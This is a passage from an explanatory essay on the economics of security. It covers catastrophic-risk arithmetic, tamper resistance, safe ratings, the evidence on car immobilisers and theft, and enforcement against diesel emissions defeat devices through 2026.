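The formula leaves out the harm to the victim. This omission matters little for ordinary theft, because the total loss is roughly proportional to the number of successful attacks. A bank that prevents half the forgeries avoids about half the losses. But if one successful attack could kill thousands of people, the important quantity is the chance that at least one attack succeeds.

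If 100 attackers each have an independent 5% chance of success, five succeed on average, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A safeguard that halves each attacker's chance also halves the expected number of successes, to 2.5, but it lowers the chance of at least one success only to 92.0%.

| Each attacker's chance | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
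| 5% | 5 | 99.4% |
| 2.5% | 2.5 | 92.0% |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 39.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 1.0% |

The same lock therefore protects very well against theft but poorly against catastrophe. To reduce the chance of a catastrophe to 1%, the defender would have to cut each attacker's chance of success to about one five-hundredth of what it was.

A measure that achieves little alone can still be well worth adding to a defence that is already strong. At the bottom of the table, where success is already very unlikely, halving each attacker's chance again would also halve the risk of catastrophe, from about 1% to 0.5%.

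### Do attackers succeed independently?

Attackers who face the same design are unlikely to succeed or fail independently, and this dependence changes the figures considerably. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the design has a flaw that all 100 attackers would find, and that otherwise none of them can get in. The expected number of successes is still five, but the chance of at least one is now only 5%. Halving the chance of such a flaw therefore also halves the risk of catastrophe.

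Schneier compares this sort of risk to floods and earthquakes, which strike everyone in a neighbourhood or no one, whereas burglaries and house fires strike a few homes each year.

When attackers share what they learn, ordinary theft becomes as hard to reduce as catastrophe. Suppose 100 attackers work independently, each with a 5% chance of success, but the first to succeed publishes a method that the rest can follow. There is then a 99.4% chance that all 100 get in, and the expected number of successes rises from five to more than 99. A lock that halves each attacker's original chance reduces that number only to 92. It prevents about 7% of the thefts, whereas it would have prevented half if the attackers had not shared the method.

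ENISA bases its rules on the worst case, in which attackers share everything, but concedes that rival criminal groups might keep a profitable method to themselves. A forger has reason to do so, since publishing the method would attract competitors and alert the bank. This is less reassuring if some of the people looking for flaws want credit for finding them.

Attackers also differ in ability. An average success rate of 5% among 100 attackers could mean that five experts are certain to succeed and 95 amateurs have no chance. Raising the cost of an attack usually deters the amateurs first. The defender would then see far fewer attempts and might reasonably feel safer, even though the chance that somebody succeeds would not have changed.

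### Attackers who don't want money

Herley limits his argument to crime for profit. He accepts that if an attacker's gain is unlimited, the profit condition no longer restrains the attacker, and the defender must again block every possible attack.

Much of the safety Herley describes also comes from being one of many possible targets. There were about two billion internet users when he was writing, so even two million criminals would have been outnumbered a thousand to one. Most accounts stayed safe because nobody was trying to get into them, but the owner of a rare and dangerous machine can't count on being overlooked.

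Schechter and Smith point out that terrorists benefit from causing damage even if they take nothing, and are likely to believe they have less to lose if caught. A large *s* may therefore not deter them. Their *V* has no natural dollar price, so comparing it with the attack cost is not much use. It makes more sense to ask whether they can afford *F* + *m* for a single use, which is $1,000,020 in the forgery example. No forger would pay that for one card, but a government or a wealthy group might pay it for one use of a weapon.

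*Tamper Resistance* mentions academics who break systems for glory and to advance the subject. A university team might spend a research grant on an attack that no thief could have afforded to develop. If the team publishes enough detail, later attackers don't have to pay *F*, and a thief need only compare his gain with *m* and *s*. The maker also learns from the publication what to repair, so whether it helps the thief depends on how quickly the repair reaches the devices already in use.

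Insiders are easier to analyse than outside thieves. Schechter and Smith expect an insider to commit a single crime against a single organisation, so he cannot spread his costs over several victims. A defender can simply compare the cost of the attack with the value of what the insider could take, but the insider's legitimate access makes that cost low.

### Can a high cost be a guarantee?

In January 2002 someone on a cryptography mailing list claimed that engineers could make devices as tamper-resistant as the threat and the value at stake required. Perry Metzger, another contributor, called this "an engineering hope, not an engineering reality" (Schoen 2002, *Limitations of limitations on RE/tampering*). He said designers hoped to make a break-in cost more than it was worth without making the protection itself too expensive.

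A stronger claim is that a cost can never be a guarantee. One argument is that if an attack has a price, somebody may be able to pay it. Another is that nobody knows the price. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed measuring a system's security by the cost of breaking into it, and argued that makers could compete on this measure. But an upper limit on that cost is easier to establish than a lower one. If someone sells a working attack for $50,000, the cost is no more than $50,000. If nobody offers one, there may still be a cheap attack that no one has found.

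Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that an attack can show a system to be insecure, but no observation can show it to be secure. For example, he had used a six-character password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which proves neither that the password was strong nor that he needed a longer one.

The first argument is too broad, because it would also rule out most of the encryption people use. An attacker with enough time could try every key. The only real exception is a random pad as long as the message, which the correspondents use once and destroy. Other ciphers rely on the search taking too long.

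The cost of an attack is a good basis for a guarantee if it is so high that no one could meet it within the stated time. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a billion machines, each testing a trillion keys a second, would need about 11 billion years to try them all. In about 20 hours, one of those machines could try every key of the old 56-bit cipher that Bond and Clayton attacked. The security of both ciphers rests on the cost of trying every key, but only the longer key puts that cost well beyond any attacker's budget.

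The second argument also applies to cryptography. The figure of 11 billion years assumes that no shortcut exists, which nobody has proved for most ciphers. Mathematicians can prove that breaking a particular system would require solving a certain hard problem, as they have for a common method of agreeing on a key over an open line. Such a proof guarantees security only if the problem really is hard. Herley notes that a successful attack would show this assumption to be mistaken. *Guarantees in Security (2024)* argues that all security claims have to develop this way, with people correcting them after each counterexample. Confidence in a cipher comes largely from the failure of many capable people to find a counterexample in public attempts.

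The work needed to break tamper-resistant hardware is harder to increase and to estimate than the work needed to break encryption. Each additional bit in an encryption key doubles the work of trying every key and adds almost no work for the user. Engineers have no comparable way to double the work of probing a chip, and they can't calculate how long someone will need to find a mistake in its design. Software is in no better position. Schoen mentions a proof that no general method can make an arbitrary program unintelligible while leaving its behaviour unchanged.

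Chips also receive less public scrutiny than ciphers. Cipher designers normally publish everything except the key, so that anyone can look for flaws. Under ENISA's rules, a chip scores more points if an attacker would need secret design information, up to 9 of the 31 required for the highest rating. These points are fair at the time of the test, because secrecy does make an attack harder, but a leak could invalidate them even if the chip itself hasn't changed. The laboratory also has little time to search for flaws, since ENISA suggests about three months of testing for a new chip.

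The cost of an attack can therefore be a guarantee, but an estimate of the cheapest known attack on a piece of hardware is usually poor evidence for one. Even a good cipher guarantees only that nobody will find the key by computation, and an attacker may be able to get it some other way. Protection depends on the cheapest attack of any kind, including those not yet known, and attacks tend to get cheaper with time.

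### Fifteen minutes and a guard

Burglary-resistant safes come with a much smaller promise that testers can check. The American testing company UL attacks sample safes and rates them by how many minutes they hold out. A TL-15 safe must withstand expert attack for 15 minutes. According to Dean Safe, an American dealer, the testers use hand tools, picking tools, carbide drills, grinding points, abrasive cutting wheels, power saws and pressure devices. The clock runs only while a tool is working on the safe and stops while testers change a broken drill bit, so a real burglary would take longer than the rating.

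The class also specifies where the attack takes place. Standards.ie, which sells copies of the standard, lists TL-15 and TL-30 as tests of the door and front face only, so a TL-15 safe with its back exposed has no rating for an attack from behind. Classes ending in X6 cover the body as well, and the most demanding, TXTL-60X6, adds torches and explosives. Resisting a drill for a given number of minutes also gives little protection against a burglar who has learned the combination. This is one reason *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (Blaze, 2004) examines forced opening separately from covert and surreptitious opening.

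Fifteen minutes would be useless if the burglar had all night. The rating becomes protection when an alarm goes off early in the attack and guards can arrive before it ends. The condition is

delay after the alarm > time for the guards to arrive

A safe that withstands drilling for 15 minutes is enough if guards arrive ten minutes after the drilling starts. If the burglar has disabled the alarm, or the guards take half an hour, the owner needs a better safe or closer guards. He can test the safe in a laboratory and the guards with a practice alarm.

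This protection doesn't depend on the burglar's motive. With the same tools, a thief who would give up at a cost of $10,000 and a fanatic who would spend $10 million are both delayed by 15 minutes. The owner doesn't have to guess what the contents are worth to a burglar, but still has to decide whom the arrangement is meant to stop, because the fanatic may bring more people, better equipment or weapons to hold off the guards.

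A remote computer can sometimes take the place of the guards. ENISA gives the example of a card that works only with an online system and has its own keys. If the system cancels those keys within days of the owner reporting the card lost, an attacker who needs a week to extract them gets nothing useful. But ENISA says an attack on keys that work across the whole system may succeed even if it takes a year, because cancelling the lost card does not cancel those keys.

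## Did harder-to-steal cars reduce car theft?

Car theft offers the best test of whether making an attack harder reduces the number of attacks. From the late 1980s, manufacturers fitted immobilisers to millions of cars, while millions without them stayed on the road, so theft rates for the two groups could be compared. *Regulating crime prevention design into consumer products*, an Australian Institute of Criminology paper, cites a review of 16 studies from four countries, 15 of which reported that immobilisers reduced theft. Researchers still disagree about how much of the fall in car theft since the early 1990s is due to immobilisers.

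### What an immobiliser stops

Before immobilisers, a thief could force the ignition lock or connect the wires behind it and drive away. *The great American car crime decline* (Farrell, 2025) quotes a 1986 estimate that perhaps 80% of American car thefts involved one well-known way of forcing the lock.

An immobiliser works separately from that lock. It keeps at least two electrical circuits switched off, usually in the ignition or the fuel pump, until the key sends the expected code. Manufacturers build this into the engine's control system, so the engine will not run even if a thief connects the right wires.

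An immobiliser only requires the driver to take the key away, and many drivers don't know their car has one. This is an advantage over older devices. Researchers in Plymouth, England, tried the doors, boots and windows of 1,000 parked cars and found 19% insecure. After a publicity campaign urging drivers to lock up, they tested another 1,000 and found 19.2% insecure.

An immobiliser does not stop a thief with a stolen key or a tow truck, and its quality also matters. Among Australian cars registered after 1991, those with an immobiliser that met the national standard had 29.0 thefts per 10,000 cars in 2000, compared with 47.8 for cars with no immobiliser and 52.8 for cars with one that did not meet the standard. The substandard devices apparently gave no protection, although owners may have been more likely to fit them to cars that thieves already favoured.

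### The Dutch natural experiment

Comparing cars with and without immobilisers can mislead, because the cars with them are mostly newer and a car's age affects its risk of theft. Researchers could avoid this problem by using a European Union rule, adopted in November 1995, that required an immobiliser in every new car sold from October 1998. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with one rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998.

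The rule depended on when a car was built, not how likely it was to be stolen, so researchers could treat it as a natural experiment, an outside change that divides similar cases into groups much as an experimenter would. In *The Engine Immobilizer*, Van Ours and Vollaard (2013) compared cars of the same model from before and after the immobiliser became standard. They used Dutch theft records from 1995 to 2008 for 24 models, from the small Suzuki Alto to the BMW 5-series, and adjusted for each car's model, age and year of manufacture, and the year of the theft. Different models got the device in different years, which helped them separate its effect from other improvements in newer cars. They also left out any model that got its immobiliser in the same year as a major redesign.

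They reported that the device made a car 72% less likely to be stolen. However, thefts of older cars without it rose by about 26% because some thieves switched to them. Criminologists call this shift to less protected targets displacement. After accounting for displacement, the researchers estimated a net reduction of 46%, which they rounded to 50%. Their estimate of displacement was imprecise, but they found no sign that thieves had turned to motorcycles instead.

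*The engine immobiliser* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2016), the published version, gives a net reduction of 40%, which is the better figure to use. Part of the difference may come from how the 2013 version converted its estimates. It estimated changes in the natural logarithm of the theft rate and reported them directly as percentages, which exaggerates large falls. A change of −0.46 in the logarithm multiplies the rate by *e*^−0.46, or 0.63, which is a fall of 37%, not 46%.

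The working paper also put the cost of preventing one theft at about €1,500. An immobiliser added no more than €50 to the cost of a car. Thieves took about 0.5% of cars a year before the rule, and a car lasted 14.5 years on average, so the cost per prevented theft was

€50 ÷ (0.46 × 0.005 × 14.5) ≈ €1,500

In the published version, manufacturers had to equip 34 cars to prevent one theft, at a cost of €1,700. That is well below the €5,000 to €12,000 that various studies estimated a car theft costs society.

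### General Motors and its competitors

American law did not require immobilisers, but General Motors (GM) began fitting them in 1986 and had put them in most of its frequently stolen models by 1994. Farrell used records of 141,385 thefts to compare those models with similar American cars without immobilisers. The figures below are thefts per 1,000 new cars built.

| | 1983–88 | 1992–95 | Change |
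|---|---|---|---|
| GM models that got immobilisers | 9.53 | 2.09 | −78% |
| Comparison models | 4.46 | 4.30 | −4% |

Theft of the GM cars fell by 77% relative to the comparison models, a figure Farrell rounds to 80%. Thieves had been stealing the GM cars at twice the rate of the others, so the two groups were not closely matched. But that gap had lasted for six years, so the GM cars' higher theft rate was unlikely to be just a run of bad luck.

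Displacement is a bigger problem. If a thief who could no longer start a GM Camaro took a Ford Mustang instead, he would have raised the theft rate in the comparison group and made the immobiliser look more effective than it was. Farrell thinks thieves moved to Chryslers and Hondas for a time, as GM and Ford protected their most vulnerable cars. The 77% therefore shows how much safer an owner was with an immobiliser than without one, rather than how many thefts the device prevented across the country. The Dutch 40% is closer to a measure of national prevention.

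### How much of the national decline?

The vehicle theft rate fell by 80% in the United States between 1990 and 2020, and by 86% in England and Wales between its 1992 peak and 2023. Farrell credits immobilisers with the whole decline in both places. In *Reducing criminal opportunity*, Home Office researchers Morgan, Shaw and colleagues (2016) tentatively credit them with a quarter to a half of the decline in England and Wales. Farrell also cites a study by Weatherburn and Rahman (2021) that attributed about half of Australia's decline to immobilisers.

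The Home Office researchers' main objection is that car theft began falling before many cars had immobilisers. Recorded thefts in England and Wales peaked in 1993, when only about one vehicle in 20 had one and thieves mostly stole older cars. Thefts then fell by 208,000 in five years, but by only 97,000 in the next five, when far more cars had the device. Until 1997, theft rates fell for cars of every age, whether or not they had good security. Burglary also rose and fell almost exactly in step with car theft. This suggests something was reducing theft in general, and the researchers mention drug epidemics, policing and the economy as possible causes.

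They estimated the immobiliser's share of the decline in two ways. First, they applied the Dutch working paper's 46% to a model of how quickly immobilisers spread through Britain, which gave 43% of the decline, or about four million thefts over two decades. The published Dutch figure would make this estimate somewhat lower. Second, they used burglary to predict car theft without immobilisers and attributed only the additional fall to immobilisers, which gave 23%. They regard this as a minimum because it assumes that immobilisers had no effect on burglary.

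The same researchers found strong evidence that immobilisers reduced theft later on. They estimated when half the vehicles in each of seven countries had an immobiliser, then compared recorded thefts in the five years before and after that point.

| | Half of vehicles protected | Thefts, five years before | Thefts, five years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 2000 | −33% | −41% |
| Scotland | 2000 | −31% | −35% |
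| Netherlands | 2000 | −5% | −44% |
| Sweden | 2000 | +9% | −39% |
| Australia | 2000 | +9% | −46% |
| United States | 2006 | −2% | −34% |
| Canada | 2006 | −6% | −46% |

Car thefts fell by 34% to 46% everywhere, but the fall came about six years later in North America, where immobilisers had spread more slowly. A general drop in crime would not easily explain why the timing of the fall in thefts matched the spread of immobilisers.

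Farrell replies that the timing fits because high-risk models got immobilisers first. The ten most frequently stolen American models of 1985 made up 8% of new vehicles but 24% of new-vehicle thefts, so protecting a few models could prevent many thefts. He says British manufacturers had also started with high-risk models, from 1988. In Australia, theft of older cars fell because a national programme had encouraged owners to add immobilisers. He considers the Dutch estimate too low because it omitted sports and luxury cars and measured displacement while unprotected cars were still plentiful. As for burglary, he suggests that many young offenders start with car theft, so making it harder may have kept some from going on to other crimes.

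These are good reasons to think that immobilisers had some effect before half of all cars had them. But they don't explain why theft of unprotected British cars fell in the mid-1990s, when displacement should have increased it. And if less car theft had led to less burglary, car theft should have fallen first, but in Scotland recorded burglary peaked a year before car theft. For Britain, the Home Office researchers have the stronger case. Immobilisers clearly prevented many thefts, but the evidence doesn't show that they caused the whole decline.

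### Who stopped stealing cars?

British researchers usually infer a thief's motive from what happened to the car. The thief probably took it for a joyride or to get home if the police found it soon afterwards, and probably sold it, whole or in parts, if it never turned up. In a review of the British evidence, Farrell writes that improved security "largely eliminated" temporary thefts but not permanent ones. Farrell and Brown (2015) report quicker and larger effects on temporary theft than on permanent theft.

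The Dutch results by type of car fit this pattern. In the 2013 paper, the reduction in theft was 75% for economy cars and 68% for city cars, but only 16% for executive cars, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. (Correctly converted from logarithms, these figures are 53%, 49% and 15%.) Executive cars had been about four times as likely to be stolen as city cars. The immobiliser therefore gave the least protection to the owners who most needed it, presumably because thieves would go to more trouble to steal a €50,000 car.

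The division between amateurs and professionals isn't exact. Morgan and colleagues note that a later version of the Dutch study found immobilisers very effective against permanent theft as well. Joyriding also persists in some places. According to CarSafe, an Australian car-security website, 77% of cars stolen in Australia are used for joyrides, temporary transport or another crime, and 37% are worth less than $5,000. Older cars without immobilisers remain popular targets there, and thieves get the keys first in more than 70% of thefts.

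Keys also came to account for a larger share of vehicle thefts in England and Wales. In the national crime survey, the share of thefts in which the thief used a key rose from 9% in 1995 to 46% in 2013–14, while the share in which the thief forced a lock, or tried to, fell from 65% to 18%. Applying those shares to the number of recorded thefts suggests that thefts with a forced lock fell from roughly 330,000 to 14,000, and thefts with a key from roughly 46,000 to 35,000. These numbers are very approximate, since the last survey included only 43 thefts, but thieves switching to keys can't explain such a large fall in forced locks.

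Some thieves did switch, however, with worse consequences for their victims. The Home Office researchers found that car-key burglaries, in which thieves break into a house to get the car keys, increased once most vehicles had immobilisers. Other thieves robbed people of their keys. In two English police areas, thieves had used keys to take 85% of the stolen cars registered after 1997. An owner who meets the thief may be hurt as well as lose the car, so counting thefts alone somewhat overstates what immobilisers achieved.

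### Hyundai and Kia

Hyundai and Kia were slower than other carmakers to make immobilisers standard in the United States, which created an unplanned test of what happens without them. *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024), an article from IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, reports that immobilisers were standard on only 17% of the two companies' 2011 models, compared with 92% of other brands' models. The two companies' share rose to 84% by 2022, and in 2023 they made immobilisers standard on every model.

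Until 2020, insurers received theft claims for Hyundais and Kias at about the national average rate. Then people posted videos on social media showing how to steal them. In the second half of 2023, their theft claim rate was more than 11 times the rate in the first half of 2020.

The videos had saved thieves the effort of working out a method, though the cars were no easier to start than before. An insurer who had taken the earlier theft rate as proof of good security would have been badly wrong.

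In February 2023 the companies began offering a software upgrade as a substitute for the missing hardware. It prevents the engine from starting unless the key is in the ignition, but it works only if the driver locks the car with the key's remote control, and many drivers habitually use the door switch instead. Some versions of the cars can't use the upgrade because they have no alarm system. Upgraded cars also get a window sticker to warn thieves.

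The Highway Loss Data Institute, which analyses American insurance claims, compared eligible cars with and without the upgrade, adjusting for model, location, driver's age and other factors. *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (Huang, 2024) gives the results for 2023, and Huang's May 2025 update adds those for 2024.

| Upgraded cars compared with others | 2024 report | 2025 report |
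|---|---|---|
| All theft claims | −53% | −46% |
| Theft of the whole car | −64% | −52% |
| Vandalism claims | +61% | +50% |

The upgrade was optional, so some of the difference may be because owners who took their cars to the dealer for it were also more careful about where they parked. But the rise in vandalism suggests that the software itself was stopping thieves. They were probably breaking into upgraded cars and failing to start them, so the owners kept their cars but had to pay for damage such as a broken window.

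Theft claims also fell for cars without the upgrade, especially in late 2024. This narrowed the gap between the two groups, so the smaller reduction in the second report doesn't mean that thieves had learned to defeat the software. By December 2024, claims for all the eligible cars were about 70% below their mid-2023 peak, although only about 40% of those cars had the upgrade in the institute's records. Huang suggests that the upgrade may have discouraged thieves from trying any Hyundai or Kia. The fashion for stealing these cars may also have passed. Either way, unprotected cars became less likely to be stolen, which is the opposite of what happened to older Dutch cars when new ones got immobilisers. The eligible cars still had 10 or 11 theft claims per 1,000 insured cars a year, while the average for all makes was below three.

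### Organised thieves

Professional thieves kept looking for ways to defeat the immobiliser. GM had to replace its first version after people found weaknesses in it, and then replaced the second with one designed to be tamper-proof. Farrell remarks that this third version "proved otherwise". In the Netherlands, thieves took about ten years to get past the EU's immobilisers, by reprogramming a car's electronics so that the engine would start without the original key. This took preparation and technical knowledge, so it was of little use to someone who wanted to steal a car just to get home.

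Keyless cars, which unlock and start when the key is close by, gave thieves another opportunity. Thieves use a relay, a pair of radio devices that carry signals between a key inside a house and the car outside, so the car receives a genuine reply from its own key. Other devices imitate a key or, as in the headlight thefts, send false messages over the car's internal network.

The tools are expensive, but a gang can reuse them. Auto Express, a British car magazine, quotes a description of criminals paying "huge sums" and potentially stealing ten cars a week. If a tool cost £20,000 (an invented figure) and a gang used it to steal ten cars a week for a year, it would add about £38 to the cost of each theft. Someone who wanted one car for one evening would not pay £20,000 for the tool.

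Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-security body, says organised gangs now account for most vehicle thefts in the country, according to Insurance Edge's *Thatcham Research welcomes new offences on car theft tech devices* (2026). Gangs' share could have grown even if they steal no more cars than they used to, because joyriders may have given up.

Nationally, new methods of theft seem to have stopped the decline without reversing it. In 2013, recorded thefts in England and Wales were 87% below their peak, and Farrell's figure for 2023 is 86%. The two figures may not use exactly the same measure, but there is no sign of a return to the early 1990s, when police recorded nearly 600,000 thefts a year. In 2016, Morgan and colleagues wondered why so few thieves were using tools that could already defeat immobilisers. They thought the price and the planning might deter casual thieves, or that fewer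 people wanted to steal cars. They worried most that word of the tools had not yet spread. The Hyundai and Kia thefts show how quickly word can spread, although those thieves needed no expensive equipment.

There is therefore good evidence that immobilisers had a large effect on opportunists. Most of them did not look for a better method when the old one stopped working, even though they could have used stolen keys. Immobilisers delayed organised thieves by several years and made each new method more expensive, but gangs that could spread this cost over many cars continued to steal them.

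### Britain's ban on theft devices

Until 2026, British police could do little about someone who merely owned a signal relay or jammer, because the law covered only its use. The Crime and Policing Act, which received royal assent on 29 April 2026 (The Open University, *Crime and Policing Act receives royal assent*), makes it an offence to possess, make, import, adapt or supply an electronic device for use in vehicle theft. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, an unlimited fine or both. According to NVCRP's *New legislation strengthens action against keyless vehicle theft*, people with a legitimate purpose, such as approved security testing or developing vehicle systems, may still have such devices.

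This approach makes tools riskier to own and sell without changing the cars. It could matter most to the suppliers, since one supplier may equip many gangs. But police still have to find the devices, and another offence may not do much to deter a gang that already risks prison for stealing cars.

The ban may also have taken effect later than some coverage implied. Auto Express' *Keyless car theft devices outlawed at last* described possession as already criminal, but *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, by the law firm DWF, listed the measures on vehicle-theft devices among those that still had to be brought into force. By July 2026, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act*, police could enter premises without a warrant to recover stolen goods they had located by electronic tracking, which may help them reach a stolen car before the thieves dismantle or export it.

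## What happens when the owner is the one who wants to tamper?

A car's owner wants its immobiliser to work, so he keeps the key indoors and calls the police if the car disappears. But some locks are there to stop the owner. A diesel pickup's computer checks that its pollution controls are working, for example, and some courts make drink-drivers fit a breath tester that prevents the car from starting if it detects too much alcohol.

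An owner who wants to get past such a lock has the machine in his own garage for as long as he likes. He can take it apart, fail, and try again next weekend. An alarm is useless because he is the person it would alert, and a broken seal matters to him only if someone else will inspect it.

The owner doesn't need much skill either, because he can buy a ready-made tool. The seller pays once to find a way around the lock and spreads that cost over all his customers. Car thieves buy tools too, but they have to use them in the street, where they might be seen, while the owner can work in private.

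### How owners remove pollution controls

Modern diesel pickups have a soot filter and catalysts that clean the exhaust. Many also inject a liquid called diesel exhaust fluid to break down nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. Onboard diagnostics, a set of sensors and software, monitor this equipment and warn the driver when something needs repair.

An owner who only unbolts the equipment will therefore get many fault warnings. To avoid them, he also needs a "delete tune", software that reprograms the engine and overrides the diagnostics so that the truck appears to run normally. Some owners do this to save on maintenance, and others to get more power or better fuel economy. The Clean Air Act, the main American air pollution law, forbids anyone from removing the controls or selling "defeat devices", which are parts or software meant to bypass them.

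Power Performance Enterprises, a Louisiana company, was one of the best-known sellers. Its owner, Kory Willis, said it had tuned more than 175,000 vehicles and was adding over 500 a week, according to the Justice Department's *Louisiana Company and Its Owner Sentenced for Manufacturing and Selling Software*.

### Counting the deleted trucks

In 2020 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that owners had removed the emissions controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickups in about a decade, or about 15% of the pickups certified with such controls. Over their remaining lives, these trucks would emit more than 570,000 tons of extra nitrogen oxides, the same amount that nine million additional trucks with working controls would emit.

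EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) bases its figure of half a million trucks on sales records from the agency's civil cases, not on inspections. It counts the delete tunes sold and assumes that each sale meant one deleted truck. It can assume this because sellers lock the software. A buyer usually has to supply his truck's identification number to unlock it, and it works on only one vehicle at a time.

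The EPA knew of 57 lines of delete-tuning products from 32 makers. It had the makers' own sales figures for 18 lines and distributors' figures for another 27. Distributors' records were incomplete, so the investigators judged whether they covered 25%, 50% or 75% of a product's sales and scaled up the recorded sales to match. For example, 3,000 recorded sales became 4,000 if they estimated 75% coverage, or 12,000 if they estimated 25%. The investigators confirmed 352,109 deleted trucks from the records alone, and scaling up raised the total to 557,478.

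The investigators estimated the extra pollution by multiplying the number of trucks by the miles each would still travel and by the extra pollution per mile. In tests, trucks with all their controls removed or disabled emitted 30 to 300 times as much nitrogen oxides as before. The extra pollution averages about one ton per truck, but the amount varies greatly with the truck's age.

| Trucks deleted | Number | Extra nitrogen oxides (tons) | Tons per truck |
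|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–06 models, with the simplest controls | 72,904 | 16,770 | 0.2 |
| 2010 and later models that use exhaust fluid | 204,066 | 329,539 | 1.6 |
| All deleted trucks | 557,478 | 570,423 | 1.0 |

The trucks with the best emissions controls made up 37% of those that had their controls removed, but accounted for 58% of the extra pollution. So as manufacturers make engines cleaner, each owner who removes the controls adds more pollution.

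The 15% is best read as a minimum. It excludes the 12 product lines for which the EPA had no sales data, sellers the EPA had not investigated, owners who reprogrammed the engine but kept the hardware, and every other kind of vehicle, from motorcycles to the largest lorries. The EPA says the figure is not an estimate of how common tampering is nationally.

The true share could be lower, however, because the scaling percentages were rough judgements and some buyers may never have used their tune or may have put the controls back later. Counting only confirmed sales, the share is 9%.

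A much higher figure of 40% also circulates. It comes from a member of the EPA's enforcement staff, who told the agency's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, that the rate could be that high among all diesel trucks. The figure also covers other types of diesel truck, partly tampered trucks, and the customers of sellers the EPA has yet to identify. It is an informed guess with no published count behind it. In the watchdog's *Report Overview with Seth Gerhart*, Gerhart, an analyst there, says "no one really knows" the true extent.

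### Fines, prosecutions and pardons

The EPA mainly pursued sellers and garages. Between fiscal years 2020 and 2023, it completed 189 defeat-device cases with penalties of over $61 million, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026). Only 17 of these were criminal, and they led to a total of 54 months in prison.

Individual owners faced little risk of federal enforcement. In 2020, the law allowed a fine of up to $4,819 for each act of tampering, but the EPA cannot stop anyone from driving a truck whose emissions controls have already been disabled. States may be able to, but they can choose whether to try, and some told the Inspector General's office that they lacked the legal authority.

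Sellers faced larger penalties, though these were often small compared with their sales. Willis and his company had to pay $3.1 million in fines and civil penalties, when the company's records typically showed sales of well over $1 million a month. Another business took in $4.3 million in two years by disabling trucks' diagnostics remotely, for up to $4,500 a truck. Its owner got four months in prison and a $25,000 fine (Reichley, 2026, *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern*). A seller can treat a fine like that as a business expense, but not a prison sentence, so criminal charges may have deterred more sellers than their small number suggests.

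In January 2026 the Justice Department stopped bringing criminal charges under the Clean Air Act for tampering with onboard diagnostics. It said it wanted to use resources efficiently and avoid "overcriminalization" (Guillén, 2026, *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions ‘defeat devices’*). By mid-February prosecutors were dropping more than a dozen cases. In July President Trump pardoned nine people convicted of such offences. In December he pardoned nine more, including Willis, as well as Willis's company (Lockridge, 2026, *Trump Issues More Diesel Emissions Pardons*).

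Tampering is still illegal. The Justice Department says it will continue to bring civil cases, and many states have their own laws. Prosecutors have five years to bring charges, so a later administration could prosecute someone who sells a delete tune today.

In a memorandum of 29 June 2026, *Lowering the Cost of Living by Promoting the Freedom to Fix*, the president told the EPA to explain which emissions repairs owners may make and to consider giving low priority to civil cases against anyone who tries in good faith to restore their own vehicle "to its original configuration". This is narrower than the memorandum's reputation, since removing a working filter takes a vehicle out of its original configuration.

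In guidance that followed on 1 July, the EPA said that a repair is lawful if the vehicle is back in its certified state before it returns to service. Arnold & Porter's *Freedom to Fix* (2026) concludes that this adds little to a policy dating from 1974. The EPA had already said in 2020 that it concentrated on companies and service shops. The larger change of 2026 was the end of criminal prosecution, which required no new law or regulation.

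### What the lock did without the law

At least part of the lock's value came from making owners depend on sellers. Anyone with a wrench can remove a filter, but few people can write a delete tune, the software that hides its absence. The EPA would have found it almost impossible to police half a million owners working privately. Because those owners needed delete tunes, it could look instead for a few dozen makers, who had websites, customers and sales records.

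If the authorities stop pursuing the makers, an owner's main obstacle is the price of the tune. In the chapter *Monitoring and Metering*, Ross Anderson sets a standard for tickets that is also useful here. He says petty fraud should be slightly inconvenient, and stronger measures should stop anyone from forging on a scale that could support a black market. The diesel lock met the first requirement, but a black market had grown up around it well before 2026, while prosecutors were still active.

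It is harder to say how much tampering the enforcement prevented. The Inspector General's office found that the EPA could not show whether its campaign had reduced sales of defeat devices. When asked for evidence of success, the official then in charge pointed out that the devices had become less visible in online searches. Most pickup owners in the EPA's count had left their controls alone, but they may have worried about the law or their warranty, or may just not have wanted to change anything.

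In July 2026 the EPA also proposed removing a tamper response from diesel engines. Many of these engines lose power, or "derate", if the driver lets the exhaust fluid run out or the system detects a fault. The response is strong because a truck that can barely move earns no money. *EPA finally unveils relaxed NOx rule* (Wolfe, 2026) calls the derate "troublesome", and truckers would probably agree, because a faulty sensor can also slow an honest driver's truck. Banks had the same problem with security modules that erased their keys when they got cold in an aircraft hold.

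Environmental groups replied that the derate was the main reason drivers kept the fluid topped up. They calculate in NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026) that if 2% of heavy vehicles on the road ran without fluid, nitrogen oxide emissions between 2027 and 2055 would rise by 2.4 to 4.3 million tons. At 20%, the increase would be about ten times as large. The groups, which oppose the rule, chose both percentages as illustrations, not forecasts, but even the lower one shows how much pollution a small share of drivers could cause. Fleets were still waiting for the final rule in mid-November, according to Clark's *What fleets need to know about EPA’s proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (2026).

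### Breath tests before driving

The alcohol ignition interlock also has to work against the person who drives the car. The driver blows into a tube, and the engine won't start if the device detects too much alcohol. The device requires further samples during the journey, because a sober friend could have given the first one. It also records every test and any sign of tampering, and the driver has to take the car to a service centre regularly so staff can read the record.

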